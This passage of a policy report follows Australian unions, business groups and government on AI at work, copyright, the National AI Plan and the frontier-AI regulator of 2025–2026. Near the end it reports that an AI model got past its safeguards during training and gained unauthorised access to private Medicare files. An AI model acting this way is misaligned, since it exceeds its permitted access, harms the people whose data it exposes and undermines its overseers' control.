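The MCA also called AI a pretext, because unions had sought consultation before employers decide on changes since the 1984 test case, and wanted it for all technology. The history is accurate, but it doesn't make the demand a bad one. If the concern is that workers hear about changes too late, a rule for all technology would follow from the Productivity Commission's own preference for technology-neutral law.

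Employers also opposed a milder role for government. In a joint statement published by the Australian Industry Group, four business bodies welcomed the Jobs and Skills Australia study's approach to skills but rejected its recommendations for central stewardship of the move to AI.

Mitchell replied that good employers already consult properly, and that the agreements would protect them by holding their competitors to the same standard. He also argued that workers won't embrace AI if they think they will lose their jobs to it. He answered the complaint about cost better than the complaint about a veto, which the ACTU could have addressed by saying what happens when talks fail. The government ruled out a union veto in April 2026 (Marin-Guzman, 2026, *Canberra Rules Out Workplace AI Union Veto*).

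### The Microsoft agreement

In January 2026 the ACTU reached a voluntary agreement with Microsoft Australia, which both sides presented as a national first. Microsoft listed three commitments:

- Microsoft would share information about AI with unions and train their leaders and staff.
- It would create ways for workers' experiences and concerns to inform how it designs and deploys AI.
- The two organisations would work together on public policy and skills.

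A separate memorandum covers Microsoft's own employees. According to the ACTU's *Australian Unions and Microsoft sign agreement on Workers’ Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it recognises their right to join a union and have it represent them, and three other unions also signed the memorandum.

The framework agreement has no legal force, and the two sides have promised only to consult in good faith if a dispute arises. Microsoft's regional head, Steven Miller, defended this in The Age's *Unions Achieve Significant Win in AI Rollout with Microsoft Agreement* (2026), saying that the industry moves so fast that "something overly rigid risks becoming redundant". That is a reason to avoid detailed technical rules, but it is less persuasive against binding promises about notice or retraining, which don't depend on the current state of the technology.

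The agreement is also with a company that mainly sells AI to other employers. If the call-centre company bought its phone agent from Microsoft, its staff might have had some influence on the design through their union, but the agreement would not give them the right to negotiate with their employer about when to introduce the agent or how many jobs to cut.

The partners planned joint training, regular ways for workers to give feedback, and pilot projects in selected industries during the first year. The most visible result has been a summit where workers told technology executives and developers about job losses, heavier workloads and biased systems. In Switzer's *Aussie unions want a say in the AI that gets deployed*, Mitchell called the event a "positive demonstration of engagement" and urged other large companies to join in. The article doesn't mention any pilot projects or changes to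 Microsoft products.

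## What happened at the roundtable, and what has the government decided since?

The Economic Reform Roundtable of 19–21 August 2025 did not adopt the ACTU's proposal for compulsory AI agreements. Treasurer Jim Chalmers promised to examine whether Australia needed an AI Act, and the ACTU reached an informal understanding with the technology industry about paying creators. In December 2025 the government chose to rely on existing law. It changed course in 2026 and announced binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Those rules include no new duty on employers to consult staff about AI.

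### Positions before the talks

Unions wanted an AI Act and compulsory agreements between employers and staff. Business groups warned that more regulation could slow AI adoption and reduce productivity gains, according to SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'*.

The Australian Treasury's *Press conference, Canberra* (2025) for 6 August records Chalmers describing three schools of thought on AI: a "let it rip" crowd, people who pretend they can turn back the clock, and the government's own "sensible middle path". The ACTU belonged to neither of the first two groups, since it wanted conditions on AI rather than a halt to it.

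A journalist asked whether the middle path included AI implementation agreements. Chalmers replied that the government listened to those ideas just as it listened to the Tech Council of Australia, the technology industry's main lobby. He would not commit to the Productivity Commission's gap analysis either, though he said the Commission's broad directions were largely consistent with his own. So he had not ruled out anything the ACTU wanted, but his views on regulation were already closer to the Commission's.

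### What the roundtable agreed

The 29 hours of discussion covered many subjects besides AI, including tax, housing, trade and road charges. McManus said at the summit that she was not calling for "over-regulating" AI and argued for a rollout centred on workers. This was a softer way of putting the ACTU's demands, but two weeks later the ACTU was still asking for compulsory consultation, AI agreements and a national authority.

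McManus also said she hadn't expected so much agreement, according to AAP's *Arts sector poised to benefit from AI content deal*. Innes Willox of Ai Group conceded that AI was a risk to business owners as well as workers, saying owners were "looking at their own future or extinction".

In a second transcript with the same title, the Australian Treasury's *Press conference, Canberra* (2025) for 21 August, Chalmers said that participants had moved "a little bit closer together" on the main legal question but had no unanimous view. He promised a gap analysis to establish whether the government could meet its objectives with existing legislation or needed "one overarching bill". He had avoided committing to a gap analysis two weeks earlier. The analysis kept an AI Act possible and was more or less what the Productivity Commission had recommended.

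Chalmers listed ten directions for reform, including making AI a national priority. He also named about ten quick actions, two of them on AI. The government would publish a plan for AI in the public service and speed up its National AI Capability Plan, including principles for data centres. He mentioned neither compulsory AI agreements nor the ACTU's proposed funding penalty in his account of the outcomes. Unions and employers came closest to agreement on skills, where Chalmers reported broad support for about six recommendations from the Jobs and Skills Australia study.

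Business groups were pleased with the roundtable. In the Business Council of Australia's *Joint press conference with BCA, ACCI, AI Group, COSBOA* (2025), Willox contrasted it with the Jobs and Skills Summit three years earlier, which he said business had left with "a done deal". Matthew Addison of the Council of Small Business Organisations said the Treasurer had confirmed a move to "regulating for growth rather than for risk". Chalmers himself spoke only of a better balance between the two. Under either approach, a new obligation on every employer looked unlikely.

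### The dispute over copyright

The biggest AI news of the week was about copyright. The interim report had asked for views on an exception for text and data mining, the bulk copying of works so that software can analyse them, for example to train an AI model. Wolters Kluwer's *Australia’s Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* traces the idea to a 2014 law reform report. Under a "fair dealing" exception, developers could use works without permission as long as the use was fair. Courts might have to consider whether the use damaged the market for the work.

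Unions objected immediately. The ACTU said on 6 August that relaxing copyright in this way meant "legitimising the theft" of Indigenous cultural property and of work by artists, journalists and academics. A day later, creative workers' groups said in the Australian Writers' Guild's *Creative workers reject proposed Text and Data Mining (TDM) exceptions* (2025) that an exception would also legalise past theft. Employers sided with the unions on this issue. The ACTU's *Unions and media bosses align on protecting creative workers and their industries* argued that people whose work makes a model more profitable should share in its success.

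The complaint behind the word "theft" was sound. Training a model in Australia on copyright works without a licence is currently an infringement, and the exception would have made at least some of that training lawful without payment to the people who made the works. But the word itself was loaded, because the Productivity Commission was only seeking views on the exception, and under a fairness test some uses would still have needed a licence.

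Both sides may have overestimated how much Australia could decide by itself. Most AI infrastructure is in the United States, where American law governs how models are trained. Strict Australian rules can't stop a company from training a model there on Australian songs, and looser rules would mainly have helped developers who wanted to train in Australia.

### What the ACTU and the Tech Council agreed

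Late on 20 August, McManus and Scott Farquhar, chair of the Tech Council, reached an understanding that their organisations would try to design a way to pay creators whose work is used to train AI. McManus called the understanding a "breakthrough". According to the Australian Financial Review, it came from an informal conversation.

Information Age's *Tech giants, unions strike AI copyright payment deal* quotes both sides on the commitment. The ACTU spoke of a path forward that "allows AI training to take place in Australia" with appropriate protections for creators. McManus said they had agreed to give a payment model "a real good go". Damian Kassabgi, the Tech Council's chief executive, was more cautious, saying there was "more work to be done on details and design" and that he looked forward to collaborating.

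The ACTU and the Tech Council had agreed to try, but they did not announce a price, a deadline, or a list of who would be paid. The MEAA welcomed the result as recognition of its members' labour rights, and the ACTU called it a positive first step, according to ABC News' *ACTU Calls AI Deal with Tech Council a Positive First Step* (2025).

The understanding also left it unclear whether creators could refuse to let companies train on their work. A pure payment scheme would let a company train on all of a songwriter's work as long as it paid her, while a consent scheme would let her refuse. By talking of theft, the unions implied that creators should have that choice, but when McManus described the deal, she promised only that they would be paid.

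### The exception ruled out

In October 2025, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out a text and data mining exception, saying that under such an exception developers could use Australian works "for free and without permission". According to *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she also asked an advisory group to consider paid collective licensing, in which one organisation licenses many owners' works and passes on the fees. The group would look at whether to write such a scheme into law or leave licensing voluntary.

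In December the Productivity Commission concluded that changing copyright law was "premature". Three things were too uncertain:

- Overseas courts had not settled how far their own exceptions extend. In May 2025 there were more than 40 cases against AI developers in the United States.
- Nobody knew whether AI would raise or lower creators' incomes.
- A market for licensing material from the open web might develop without any change in the law.

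The Productivity Commission recommended that the government monitor these issues for three years and then consider an independent review if they remained unresolved. This gave unions the immediate result they wanted, but the Commission did not accept their argument. It thought an exception might still be appropriate if creators' incomes kept growing and the legal uncertainty cleared up, while the ACTU opposed any weakening of copyright.

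Its analysis also helps explain why a payment model is hard to design. A developer can negotiate with a newspaper publisher or a record label, but general-purpose models also need huge amounts of ordinary web text. The organisation behind Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, estimates that the archive supplies 70–90% of the training data for many language models. The owner of a small blog may be impossible to identify, and removing the blog would hardly affect the model, so a developer would offer almost nothing for it. The ACTU and the Tech Council could probably have found a way to pay established artists, but not everyone whose writing is online.

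No joint model appears to have followed. In June 2026 Farquhar again called for urgent copyright reform, this time to attract investment in data centres. Music industry leaders replied that his central claims about licensing were factually wrong, according to Mediaweek's *‘Receipt for robbery’*. In ARIA's *Open letter*, creators complained that technology companies, having failed to win the exception, were now proposing new funds instead. The creators wanted the "right to say yes or no" as well as payment, a point the McManus–Farquhar understanding had left open.

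### The National AI Plan

Unions also kept pressing for rules on AI at work. At the ACTU's symposium on 3 September, Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, told them that "consultation and collective bargaining must cover algorithmic management and technological change". Algorithmic management means using software to allocate, schedule or assess people's work. In the speech, published as the Australian Treasury's *Fair work in the age of AI* (2025), Leigh praised the ACTU's role at the roundtable but announced no new law. He said two measures had come out of the talks, both of them plans Chalmers had already promised.

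The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December. Its chapter *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, said established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. Existing regulators would identify harms in their own areas, and the government would add targeted laws where needed. 9News' *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan* (2025) reported that the government had agreed to pause the mandatory guardrails. A week later, the Productivity Commission described the guardrails as the government's "previous" proposal.

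The chapter on workers, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Spread the benefits*, sounded much closer to the ACTU's position. It said workers and unions "must have a strong voice" in how workplaces adopt AI, and employers should consult them meaningfully, including about the design of systems. It also said staff should know how software measures their performance. But the plan created no new legal duty for employers to do any of this.

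The plan also listed an analysis of workplace relations law as work still to be done. Chalmers had said in August that the government would use a gap analysis to decide between existing law and a single Act, but it settled on existing law as the foundation before it knew whether existing workplace law was adequate. It had finished a review of consumer law, which found that buyers of AI products have the same strong protections as buyers of anything else.

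The Australian Treasury's February note, *Progress of Economic Reform Roundtable* (2026), recorded that both AI plans had been released. The note covered only the ten quick actions, which did not include the gap analysis on an AI Act.

Unions reacted mildly to the plan, at least in the comments the press carried. In November they had already welcomed its new AI Safety Institute as "a vital tool for all regulators", as techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* reported. When the full plan appeared, Joseph Mitchell said the institute would play an important role in holding technology companies accountable, according to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. In August the ACTU had accused the Productivity Commission of selling out workers with advice on regulation very similar to the plan's.

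The institute, funded with A$29.9 million, also fell well short of the National AI Authority the ACTU had asked for. Its job was to test models, share what it learned, and advise ministers and regulators, while enforcement stayed with existing regulators. Business groups welcomed the plan too, according to *Business groups welcome National AI Plan* (Partis, 2025).

### The change of course in July 2026

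Seven months later the government began moving towards binding rules. On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national standards for AI and created an Office of AI in his department to design and legislate them. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the office was also to "unlock AI training in Australia" while giving creators strong copyright protection. The ACTU and the Tech Council had adopted similar aims a year earlier. Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026) noted that copyright reform was still unresolved, though the government had signalled that creators should keep control over the use of their work.

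White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called the announcement a reversal of the voluntary approach and concluded that the government now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation. That was a fair reading of the policy's direction, but the July requirements were mostly about data centres. Operators would have to put as much power into the grid as they used and meet standards for water and energy efficiency. The requirements would not have helped a call-centre worker worried about an AI phone agent.

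On 20 July, the government added a list of AI safety priorities, summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). It promised to legislate a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to build in safety from the start. Its commitment on work was weaker. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the government would "pursue" AI safety in the workplace through a forum of government, employers and unions. Unions can use the forum to argue for stronger consultation rights, but the forum does not itself grant them.

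Unions appear to have said little in public about the Office of AI when it began. The ACTU later said it had argued that legal protections must be in place before frontier models, the most advanced ones, are trained in Australia. This is stricter than its position in 2025, when it issued a statement with the Tech Council asking only for protections for creators alongside the training.

### The work safety review

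A review of Australia's model work health and safety laws, released on 19 October 2026, addressed some of the unions' workplace complaints. It called for a national strategy on AI covering surveillance, the allocation and intensity of work, and workers' loss of control over their jobs. It also recommended stronger rights to representation and consultation, and better enforcement. The ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) supported the changes and argued that unions should be able to take action themselves when employers break safety laws.

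Safety law may address some of these complaints better than the consultation terms in awards and enterprise agreements. A safety rule could directly limit a dangerous pace of work, such as the one Woolworths warehouse staff complained of, whether a manager or a computer sets it. So far these are only recommendations, and a national strategy need not include any enforceable rule.

### The Medicare breach and the new regulator

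The strongest regulation came after an incident that had little to do with employment. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got past its safeguards during training and gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), the model breached a section that held private files. OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that officials checked once a day.

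The government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations, as Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported. Two were to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models, and to consider criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply.

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safety and security standards for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia, along with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counted six duties. Between them, Xinhua and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described the main requirements:

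- **Independent evaluation:** companies must let outsiders test their models.
- **Security controls:** these must cover every stage of development and deployment.
- **Incident reporting:** companies must notify the government rapidly when something goes wrong.
- **Risk assessment:** companies must assess the dangers their systems pose.
- **Disclosure:** companies must keep providing information about their safety and security frameworks.

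The reporting duty addresses the Medicare case most directly, because three months passed before the government learned of the breach. Most of the other duties regulate what a company does to prevent harm, and the Productivity Commission had criticised the 2024 guardrails for regulating processes in this way. But the new standards apply to far fewer organisations. The guardrails would have covered an employer that used software to select job applicants, whereas the new duties apply to developers of the most advanced models.

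The government had not set a date for introducing the legislation at the announcement, and it does not appear to have published a bill since. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected legislation in early 2027 and noted that the size of the civil penalties was still unspecified. Without a bill, it is hard to judge how independent the evaluators will be or which companies will count as frontier developers.

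In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, the ACTU congratulated Albanese and noted that unions had been calling for legislated protections since 2024. It said the Medicare breach was ample evidence that "we can't trust these companies to regulate themselves".

In the same release, the ACTU said Qantas had announced that day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it sped up its use of AI. It also mentioned sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ and the software company Canva. The ACTU wanted workers' rights to protect people from the harmful deployment of AI as well as its development. The duties announced on 10 November don't provide that protection. Neither they nor the July priorities, as the government described them, include a new obligation on employers to consult staff about AI. Qantas staff would have to rely on the consultation terms already in their awards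 and enterprise agreements.
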